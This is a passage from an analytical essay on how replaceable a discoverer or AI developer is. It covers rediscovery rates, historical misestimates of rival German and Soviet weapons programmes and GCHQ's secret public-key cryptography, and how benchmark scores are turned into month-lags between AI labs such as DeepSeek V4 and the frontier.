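The studies of ordinary research measure how often two people make a discovery at about the same time. For judging the time saved, what matters is how long a discovery would have waited if its discoverer had dropped it. Clancy converts one into the other by assuming a constant chance of arrival, as Loury did for races. If p is the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in any one year, the chance that nobody has made it after n years is

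(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to four yearly chances. The bottom row is the invented case, in which the rival has a 50% chance of arriving within six months.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still unmade after 1 year | Still unmade after 5 years | Still unmade after 20 years | Time until discovery is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 54% | 23 years |
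| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 6 months |

At 2 to 3 per cent a year, more than half of all discoveries would still be missing after twenty years. Clancy uses 10 per cent as an illustrative rate for important ideas, which would leave only 12 per cent missing. Even 10 per cent is far below the rate the invented case requires. The general record of science gives no reason to expect a rival six months behind, so people who believe in one must be relying on what they know about that rival.

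The conversion depends on the period the 2 to 3 per cent covers. Clancy treats it as a yearly chance, which is right if a project takes a year. If a project takes two years, the same chance covers two years, and 74 to 82 per cent of discoveries would still be missing after twenty years.

Hill and Stein's data point the other way. Their 2.9 per cent covers only the interval between depositing a structure and publishing it. If that interval is about four months, the chance of a second discovery within a year is about 8.4 per cent, and only 17 per cent of structures would still be unsolved after twenty years. This is a large correction, but it may not apply to other fields. A protein's shape has one right answer, and everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved, so structural biologists are more likely than most scientists to work on the same problem.

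The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. The yearly chance of a discovery may rise as people learn more about the subject around it, or fall if researchers move on and forget the question.

An average rate also hides how much ideas differ in their chance of being discovered. Suppose that 80 ideas out of 100 each have a 0.5 per cent chance of being discovered in a given year, and the other 20, the promising ones, each have a 10 per cent chance. The average is 2.4 per cent, which would leave 62 of the 100 undiscovered after twenty years. With the separate rates, about 75 would be undiscovered, but only two or three of those would be promising ones. Someone who applied the average to a promising idea would greatly overstate how much its discoverer mattered.

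### Scientists cut off from one another

Long waits for a second discoverer are hard to observe, because once a discovery is public, other people learn about it and stop looking. But war or politics has occasionally separated two groups of scientists for years.

Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. The researchers compared each paper's title with the five most similar titles from each group of countries. Before 1914, a typical American paper had about as close a match in Germany and its allies as at home. During the war, the matches from the enemy side got steadily worse. Afterwards the gap stopped growing but did not close.

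This suggests that separated scientists drift towards different questions. It is weaker evidence that they miss each other's discoveries, because a title usually gives a paper's topic but not its findings. Governments at war also set their scientists new tasks, so the two sides might have drifted apart somewhat even if the post had kept running.

The Cold War separation lasted longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also describes, compared Soviet and American mathematics. From the 1930s Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow, and in the 1950s his student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem of David Hilbert's and founded a new field. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than you would expect from their numbers. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. Around 1990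 he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

At a rediscovery rate of 2 to 3 per cent a year, most Soviet discoveries would have been unknown in the United States if the two countries had been completely isolated. Yet when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became easily available, the total number of papers and the citations they received changed little. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the United States, or perhaps Americans had found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the hundred most cited Soviet papers that had stayed inside the country had an American counterpart. That would be a much better test than anecdotes about Kolmogorov or Diaconis.

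### Goals that everyone can see

Many of these results make more sense if more people search for discoveries that look valuable beforehand. Hill and Stein tested this in a companion study by predicting how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. More teams worked on the proteins with high predictions. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

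Other evidence supports this. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after he allowed for how much they had published.

Clancy concludes that if people can see that an idea will be important, somebody else would probably find it if its discoverer didn't. A discovery that looks important only afterwards is less likely to have a second discoverer, because few people are trying to make it. Lemley similarly says that the exceptions, inventions with only one inventor, often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, which rivals could not have been racing to make.

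Potter offers some evidence against Clancy. His list includes inventions that everybody wanted, such as the miners' safety lamp, and discoveries whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction. He still found parallel efforts for more than half of the list. But he did not calculate separate rates for the two kinds, and he considers the evidence weak because sorting the list would be very difficult. If most of the 190 were things that people already wanted, the high overall rate would be little evidence about the others.

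### A gold medal and a language model

AI researchers had long aimed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of it, so everyone knew the goal was close. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that they had each reached gold-medal standard. Each had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. If either company had not existed, the other might well have reached the same result in the same week.

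But the two-day gap makes them look closer than they were. The contest is held once a year, so a developer that was ready in February and one that was ready in June would both have shown it in July. The two efforts also weren't fully independent, since both companies were training reasoning models after OpenAI had announced o1. The olympiad is good evidence that a visible goal attracts several capable teams, but we can't tell from it how long one of them would have taken without the other.

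OpenAI's early GPT models may be a case of the opposite kind. Alec Radford and three colleagues published the first one in June 2018. They trained a Transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then adapted it to other tasks. Two other groups had published versions of the general idea of training on plain text first earlier that year, and Google released BERT in October. Google's researchers had read the GPT paper and compared their results with it, so BERT was not fully independent, but it is hard to believe that the idea would have taken long to appear without OpenAI.

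Far fewer people were willing to bet that a model that only continued text would become generally useful if made large enough. Merton observed that a discovery can go unused until somebody makes it again, and much the same can happen inside a company. Google had invented the Transformer, but it was not a replacement for OpenAI while its leaders, like Meta's, were declining to make the same bet.

If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, another developer would probably have built a model of that size. Nvidia trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, a few months before GPT-3. But both projects came after GPT-2, which had shown that larger models wrote better text. They are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI was replaceable by 2020, and much weaker evidence that it was replaceable in 2018.

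The critic's claim that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI is not extreme by the standards of the table. If "a few years" means a 50 per cent chance that another developer would have released one within three years, the yearly chance was about 21 per cent, twice what Clancy uses for an important idea. A long delay is plausible, but the case for it rests on a few decisions inside a few companies, and one different decision at Google could have removed most of the delay.

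Once such a bet succeeds in public, as OpenAI's did with ChatGPT, everyone can see the goal, and the developer that made the bet becomes easier to replace. The model in the invented case finds flaws in software, and companies, governments and criminals would all have wanted one like it before it existed. Several teams were probably trying to build one, but only evidence about those teams could show whether any of them was six months away.

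## How rival secret programmes were judged in the past, and with what error

If the rival in the invented case works in secret, observers who put it six months behind the leader must have inferred that from what they could see from outside. Governments have judged foreign weapons programmes this way for decades, and historians have since checked some of their estimates against archives.

Four well-known cases went wrong in different directions. American scientists feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not building. American analysts then expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and in 1960 they forecast at least 35 times as many Soviet long-range missiles as the Soviet Union turned out to have. When American academics published a new kind of cryptography in 1976, they did not know that a British agency already had it. (Historians write more about bad estimates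 than good ones, so these cases can't show how often estimates go wrong.)

### The German atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany were the first to split uranium, in 1938, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Allies also knew that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States, according to HistoryNet. After Allied commandos and bombers damaged a Norwegian heavy water plant, the Germans quickly rebuilt it. Heavy water is a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on ordinary uranium, and a reactor can produce plutonium for a bomb.

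In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American plutonium laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Restricted Data, a blog by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as clever as American ones and had seen the same possibilities. The assumption also suited him, because he wanted the American project to move faster.

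Compton was right about what the Germans knew but wrong about what they would do with it. In 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany stopped treating the bomb as a priority. The Germans thought building one would take an immense effort and that the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed either. They continued a modest programme of reactor research.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that a German bomb was unlikely. It had a spy at a German scientific publisher, it could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and it saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, agreed, but he wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough uranium. In February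 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing that race to them in the past tense.

To find out more, the Allies sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing troops to seize papers, equipment and scientists. Its scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, knew many of the Germans personally. According to The New York Review of Books, he was not a nuclear physicist and had learned little about the American project, so he could question prisoners without giving much away. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg. The scientists captured there would not talk, but they had left behind a large collection of papers. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced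 until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining material and people.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did not wait that long. He had joined the bomb project because of the German threat, and by the end of 1944 he considered that threat gone. He later wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos at that point, though Wellerstein mentions that other factors may have contributed.

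Rotblat and Groves had much the same evidence but required different degrees of certainty. Rotblat stopped when a German bomb had become very unlikely, while Groves wanted no basis for doubt. By Groves's standard, a possible rival can justify a project almost indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a secret programme doesn't exist until they control the country it would be in.

After the war the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes their reactions to the news of the American bomb. Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission, did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed his superiors and that the bomb did not work. The Germans had assumed that the Americans would fail because they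 themselves had found the task too hard, much as Compton had assumed that the Germans would try because the Americans were trying.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Americans next had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. The task fell to the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), part of the newly founded CIA. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces ORE's estimates from 1946, and a collection of declassified documents (Burr, ed., 2009) adds the last one.

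| Date of estimate | When the first Soviet bomb was expected |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | the same |
| 20 September 1949 | most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The last estimate in the table was made three weeks later, but it still put the first bomb in the future. Over nearly three years of further work, the estimates had become more precise but less accurate.

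Forecasters who give both an earliest date and a likely date can choose afterwards which one to defend. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that his agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb was wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, which the agency had called the earliest date that was even remotely possible. Counting from the date it had called most probable, the error was almost four years.

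The error came mainly from underestimating how much uranium the Soviet Union had. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little of its own, so analysts expected its programme to run short. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

The CIA had evidence that should have made it doubt the surveys. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending 30 tons of distilled calcium to the Soviet Union by train every month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was used only in nuclear work, to separate uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium. In a June 1947 report, analysts recognised that the shipments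 pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they trusted the estimate of Soviet ore reserves more and argued that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore to supply the reactors.

The same report also worked out a worst case from the American timetable. It assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, when their first reactor started, and would now go as fast as the Americans had. The Americans had needed 31 months from that point to their first test, which put the Soviet bomb in January 1950, a date the report called the absolute lower limit.

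The first Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the Soviets tested their bomb 32 months later, so the American timetable was a very good guide to how long this stage would take. The worst case was wrong by only about four months, because the analysts had assumed too late a start date for the reactor. They made a far bigger mistake by treating the worst case as barely possible and preferring a date more than three years later.

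Steury is more critical of the American timetable, which he thinks was the wrong standard because it left out everything a follower gains, including published American reports, captured German scientists, spies and the certain knowledge that a bomb could work. But those gains may be why a country devastated by the war could keep up with the American pace at all.

The historian David Holloway, cited by Burr, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. ORE had assumed that it saved them nothing, and the CIA still thought so in July 1950. The Soviet test came 49 months after the American one, so if Holloway is right, the Soviets would have needed 61 to 73 months without espionage. They might have taken longer still without the American example, because Stalin might not have decided to push for a bomb as early as 1945. British intelligence, which like the CIA counted on the uranium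 shortage to slow the Soviets, had forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951, which would have been about right for a programme without spies.

### The missile gap

The next large error was in the opposite direction, an overestimate of the Soviet missile programme. In August 1957 the Soviets announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type of missile that can carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. In October they launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next four years many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and in greater numbers than the United States.

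US intelligence agencies regularly agreed on forecasts of the Soviet force. Most of the forecasts in the table come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The June 1961 forecast and the later count come from Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of declassified material.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | possibly 500 missiles, between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
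| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Later count | 4 launchers in mid-1961 |

The error was smaller for later years but still large. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 350 to 450 launchers for mid-1963, and the Air Force forecast 640. The actual number was 91.

American radar and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests, and the analysts got the technical facts largely right. In August 1959 a panel of experts correctly estimated the missile's weight. The panel had expected 20 to 30 tests since its last meeting, but the Soviets had carried out only 15, so it inferred that they were not in a great hurry. That was a good inference, but the forecasts that followed were still much too high, because the analysts had almost no evidence about how many missiles the Soviets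 were putting into service.

The analysts filled this gap by assuming what the Soviets would want. ICBMs could threaten American bomber bases, which were very exposed in 1961, so it seemed obvious that Soviet leaders would build as many as they reasonably could. The estimate of September 1961, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), concluded that they had probably decided in about 1958 to build very few of their first missile, because it was cumbersome, though powerful, and to concentrate on a better one. Until then the analysts had judged the Soviets' abilities fairly well but missed their decision, as Compton had done with Germany.

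Financial interests also affected the estimates. Bird and Bird observe that the highest figures came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force. In August 1960 the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, using the same limited evidence, expected about 50. Even in September 1961, when the other agencies had lowered their estimates to between 10 and 25 launchers, the Air Force still estimated about 50.

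Satellites did most to correct the forecasts. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found only a few sites. The United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 at the latest, and probably from 1959.

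### A rival that had already arrived

For most of history, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the practical version now known as RSA.

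Three people at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis worked out the general idea by 1970, Clifford Cocks found what was essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel, which Diffie and Hellman also discovered.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
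| Agreeing on a key in the open | January 1974 | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |

GCHQ admitted this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman were almost three years behind GCHQ, but no public information would have revealed it. Someone estimating their lead that year would have compared them with other universities.

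This is an unusually clean example of independent arrival, because GCHQ told the American academics nothing. The intervals in the table are therefore good evidence of how long the world needed to make these discoveries a second time. (RSA did build on the paper by Diffie and Hellman, so the two discoveries in public were not independent of each other.)

GCHQ was also a poor replacement for Diffie and Hellman. It made little practical use of its discovery, since the computers of the time were slow, and kept it secret for twenty years after everyone else had the method. A rival that hides a capability does not reduce the difference that a public discoverer makes to the public. If Diffie and Hellman had failed, the public would have had to wait for another academic, though perhaps not for long, since Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had begun working on a similar idea in 1974.

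### What each method can miss

In all four cases the observers, or the people who might have observed, had only a handful of methods to choose from.

Counting scarce inputs works only if the rival has to use the input and the observer knows about every source of it. The uranium estimates failed because of unknown mines, and a second count, of heavy water, failed because the Soviets did not need any. In a note on the estimate of July 1949, the State Department reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. A bomb that relied on heavy water alone could not be ready before mid-1951. A reactor can also use very pure graphite, but the Americans had not heard even an unreliable rumour that the Soviets were making any. The note did not rule out graphite, which the Soviets had in fact used. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the head of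 the Soviet programme told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

Key people are easier to find than secret factories. Western agencies opened letters that German scientists in the Soviet Union sent to their families, and worked out that one group was together because its members all used the same Moscow post office box. A German physicist who had interviewed for a job at a Soviet uranium plant told Western intelligence what he had seen there once he was home. But the letters mostly revealed where the scientists were, with very little about how far their work had progressed. Watching people also requires knowing whom to watch. Anyone who followed the famous cryptographers of 1973 would have missed Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ.

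A secret programme can also be revealed when its scientists suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. He could infer that the Americans were taking the subject seriously, but not whether they were one year or ten from a bomb. Silence also means little when an organisation is silent about everything. Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the war began, and GCHQ never published anything about its work on codes.

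Informants can report a rival's intentions, which counting factories cannot reveal. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had access to better information than Penkovskiy but lied about it. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Even an honest informant may know only part of a programme. Restricted Data warns against treating Hahn's disbelief at Farm Hall as proof of what all the German scientists knew, because they had shared so little with one another.

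A true report can also mislead. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The Soviet leader's disappointment shows mainly that progress was slower than he had hoped. It seemed to support a late date for the bomb, but an impatient leader might just as well speed a project up.

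Physical traces are the hardest evidence to fake. Goudsmit's team had tested German river water for radioactivity. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust in its filters, and within three weeks scientists had established that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb. The detection system's previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. The dust was collected only after the Soviets had tested the bomb, too late to help forecast it.

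Traces are much less useful for showing that a rival has nothing. Finding one site proves that a country has missiles, but proving that it has hardly any requires searching nearly everywhere. In April 1960, analysts who had examined about 95 suspected launch sites could confirm only the known test range. The Air Force replied that the real sites must be somewhere else.

Projecting from one's own timetable is the easiest method, because it needs no information about the rival. It led to both overestimates and underestimates of rivals' speed, because it doesn't account for their choices or shortcuts. Compton expected the Germans to move as fast as the Americans, but they had decided not to race for a bomb. ORE recognised that the Soviets might move as fast as the Americans, but thought it very unlikely.

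The observer's own experience is a more reliable guide to how large a project has to be. As the Manhattan Project grew, it became harder to believe that Germany could be hiding anything similar. Analysts used American missile bases in the same way, calculating that a force of 500 Soviet ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers. They could not explain why nobody had seen any trace of such an effort. This lack of evidence should have counted for more than it did, and the analysts who raised it were closer to the truth than those who assumed the missiles were out of sight.

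### What the archives settle

Judging a programme afterwards from its own records is far more reliable, but it can take decades. Goudsmit made some of the Farm Hall conversations known in 1947, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, but Britain did not release the full transcripts until 1992. By then, the people who needed to know how close Germany was to a bomb had long since made their decisions.

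Historians still disagree about how far the German programme got. Mark Walker, a leading historian of the programme, concluded that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists thought a bomb could not be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. He also found that, contrary to what some writers have suggested, the scientists had not conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. The German historian Rainer Karlsch believes that the programme got much further. Wellerstein is not convinced by Karlsch's main argument, but thinks that Karlsch's documents show that Alsos missed things. Steury, writing in a CIA journal, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That is very hard to reconcile with a small research programme that had not produced a working reactor.

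Weaker evidence also keeps the argument going. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a self-published compilation, quotes a March 1945 letter in which Gerard Kuiper, a member of Alsos, worried that Germany might still win if it developed "certain high explosives" in time. The compilation takes this as a sign that Alsos still feared an atomic bomb, although the quoted passage does not mention one. Rider Institute also argues that Alsos failed to investigate important sites, and that any advanced work it did find could still be classified. The first point may well be fair, but the second could be used to explain away any lack of evidence, just as the Air Force explained away the missing missiles.

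Part of the disagreement is over what "close" means. It can mean how much a programme had built by a given date, which archives can show, and they give little support to the claim that Germany was close to a bomb. It can also mean how soon Germany would have had a bomb if it had made a different decision in 1942, which no document can establish. Holloway's estimate of how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme has the same limitation, although Soviet archives can show which American secrets reached which scientists. The number of Soviet missile launchers in 1961 is no longer disputed, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened under different decisions.

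### Which methods work on AI developers

Some of these methods can be used on a company that trains AI models, and a few are easier to use than they were on the Soviet Union.

| Method | Counterpart for AI developers | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting scarce inputs | yes: chips and electrical power | what the developer uses them for, and how efficiently |
| Tracking people and publications | yes: hiring, departures and papers | newcomers, and work that a company never publishes |
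| Intercepts and informants | partly: leaks and former staff | teams that the informant did not belong to |
| Physical traces of success | no | a finished model leaves nothing in the air or water |
| Counting finished weapons from above | no | a model is a file, and a copy of it looks like any other data |
| Projecting from one's own timetable | yes | shortcuts, and different priorities |
| Archives | partly: emails that come out in lawsuits | most of what happened, for years |

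Data centres are large and need a lot of electricity, so satellites and planning records can reveal them, much as photographs revealed missile sites. But the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, whereas uranium had few other uses. Chip counts can also mislead because a developer that finds a better method needs fewer chips, just as the Soviets needed no heavy water once they had chosen graphite.

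Observers of AI also have an advantage over analysts of Soviet missiles, because rival AI developers sell their products to the public. Anyone can test a released model and compare it with the leader's. Such a test is much better evidence than a count of chips, but it is possible only once the rival chooses to release the model.

Before that, an observer in the invented case might learn that the rival has enough chips, has hired software security experts and has stopped publishing on the subject. These signs would fit a rival that will finish in July, but also one that finished in December, before the leader, and kept it secret.

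## How far apart AI developers are, and what the measurements measure

The time-saved formula uses a number of months, so analysts must convert the difference in released models' test scores into time. To do this, they fit a statistical model, look up when earlier models had the rival's score, and decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. For the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in spring 2026, different choices led to estimates ranging from two months to more than eight.

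### How test scores become months

Averaging a model's marks is a poor way to compare it with others, because models have often taken different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory. In the simplest version, a model with capability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ, and

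chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50 per cent. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses this version, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as good. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

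The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks in a similar way. It also estimates a slope for each benchmark, which is how sharply its scores rise with capability. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Since April 2024 the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average 8 points behind the frontier. At that rate of 1.25 points a month, they were roughly 6.4 months behind. Epoch AI's own average was only four months, because it used a lenient test of when a model has caught up. It resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated all the scores each time, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples.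 If it had required the open model to have the higher score, the average would have been six months.

### Looking back and looking forward

A *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the frontier was at the rival's current level. A *forward-looking lag* is how long the rival will take to reach the current frontier. The two can differ greatly. Suppose in the invented case the leader and its rival had equally good models on 31 December, and the leader's new model on 1 January scored 7.5 points higher. On 2 January the backward-looking lag is about a day, because the frontier was at the rival's level until the day before. If the rival improves by 1.25 points a month, its forward-looking lag is six months.

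When both developers improve steadily, the lags depend on their speeds. If the rival is G points behind, the leader gains a points a month and the rival gains b, then

backward-looking lag = G ÷ a

forward-looking lag = G ÷ b

If the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 1.25 points a month, the backward-looking lag is 4.8 months. The forward-looking lag is also 4.8 months if the rival gains 1.25 points a month, but it is 12 months if the rival gains only 0.5.

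Replaceability depends on how long the world would have waited for what the leader has now, so estimating it requires the forward-looking lag. Most published figures instead give the backward-looking lag, which is how long the rival took to reach a level the leader has already passed, because it can be calculated from past scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), calls the forward-looking version a forecasting exercise, which depends on assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI will speed up its own development. Even a perfect forecast would give only the follow time, and any help the rival got from the leader would still have to be added to get the time saved.

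One way to measure a lag without forecasting is to count only cases where the follower has already caught up. *How far behind are open models?* does roughly this with 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the release of the first closed model to pass a threshold and the release of the first open model to pass it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is 4.3 months for every threshold where o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 was the first open one.

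But many of the recent clocks are still running because no open model has passed the threshold yet. An average of the finished clocks for recent leaders would be too short, because it would include only the thresholds that open models reached quickly. The analysis therefore assigns each finished clock to the date of the open model that stopped it. This can make a model look further behind than it is. When a commenter asked how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 could have been ten months behind on one benchmark, the reply was that the model itself was closer than that, but it was the first open model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed ten months earlier.

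### Why estimates for DeepSeek V4 ranged from two months to eight

DeepSeek released V4 in late April 2026. In its technical report, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, DeepSeek said V4 was better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and marginally worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It concluded that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, reviewers thought it felt further behind than that.

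CAISI looked at the benchmarks DeepSeek had published and found V4 about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. On its own benchmarks, CAISI found V4 about level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Epoch AI's index gives two more estimates of V4's lag, depending on how close two scores must be to count as equal. The index puts V4 at 149.7 and GPT-5 at 150.0. If even that small difference counts, the frontier passed V4's level when GPT-5 came out, 8.5 months before V4. But when Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models, it treats scores within one point as equal. By that rule, V4 matches the frontier as it stood until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, and the lag is 5.2 months.

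| Basis of the comparison | V4 counts as level with | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek published | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | models between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| ECI, scores within one point count as equal | the frontier until November 2025 | 5.2 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, no allowance for small differences | the frontier just before GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

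Random error explains very little of this spread. CAISI gives V4's score a margin of 28 points either way. If the frontier went from about 800 points to 1,260 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it gained about 54 points a month, so the margin is worth roughly two weeks. The choice of benchmarks matters far more. V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and on one of its two science tests, and was one percentage point behind on the other. It was well behind on three tests:

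| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity challenges) | 46% | 32% |

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, so the single puzzle test counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined. These models also all scored above 90 per cent on every mathematics test, which left V4 little room to pull ahead. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would have found no lag behind Opus 4.6.

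There are other reasons to be wary of CAISI's figure. CAISI developed two of the three tests on which V4 did worst. PortBench is not public, so developers cannot train on it, but outsiders cannot check it either. CAISI estimated V4's cybersecurity result from only part of the test. It also limited how much text a model could use on some tasks, which may lower the scores of models that need to reason at greater length.

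CAISI's scores are hard to combine with anyone else's. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noticed that CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, while the official result was about 69 per cent. CAISI averages the tasks differently from the benchmark's owners, so the difference does not mean CAISI favoured either side.

CAISI also belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants American AI to lead. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In the V4 evaluation, however, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to make sure it was running the model properly. Epoch AI, which is not a government body, used a different mix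 of tests and also put V4 almost exactly at GPT-5's level. This is good evidence that politics did not produce the eight-month figure, though it does not settle whether the gap should be counted from GPT-5's release date.

### A long-run average and a percentage

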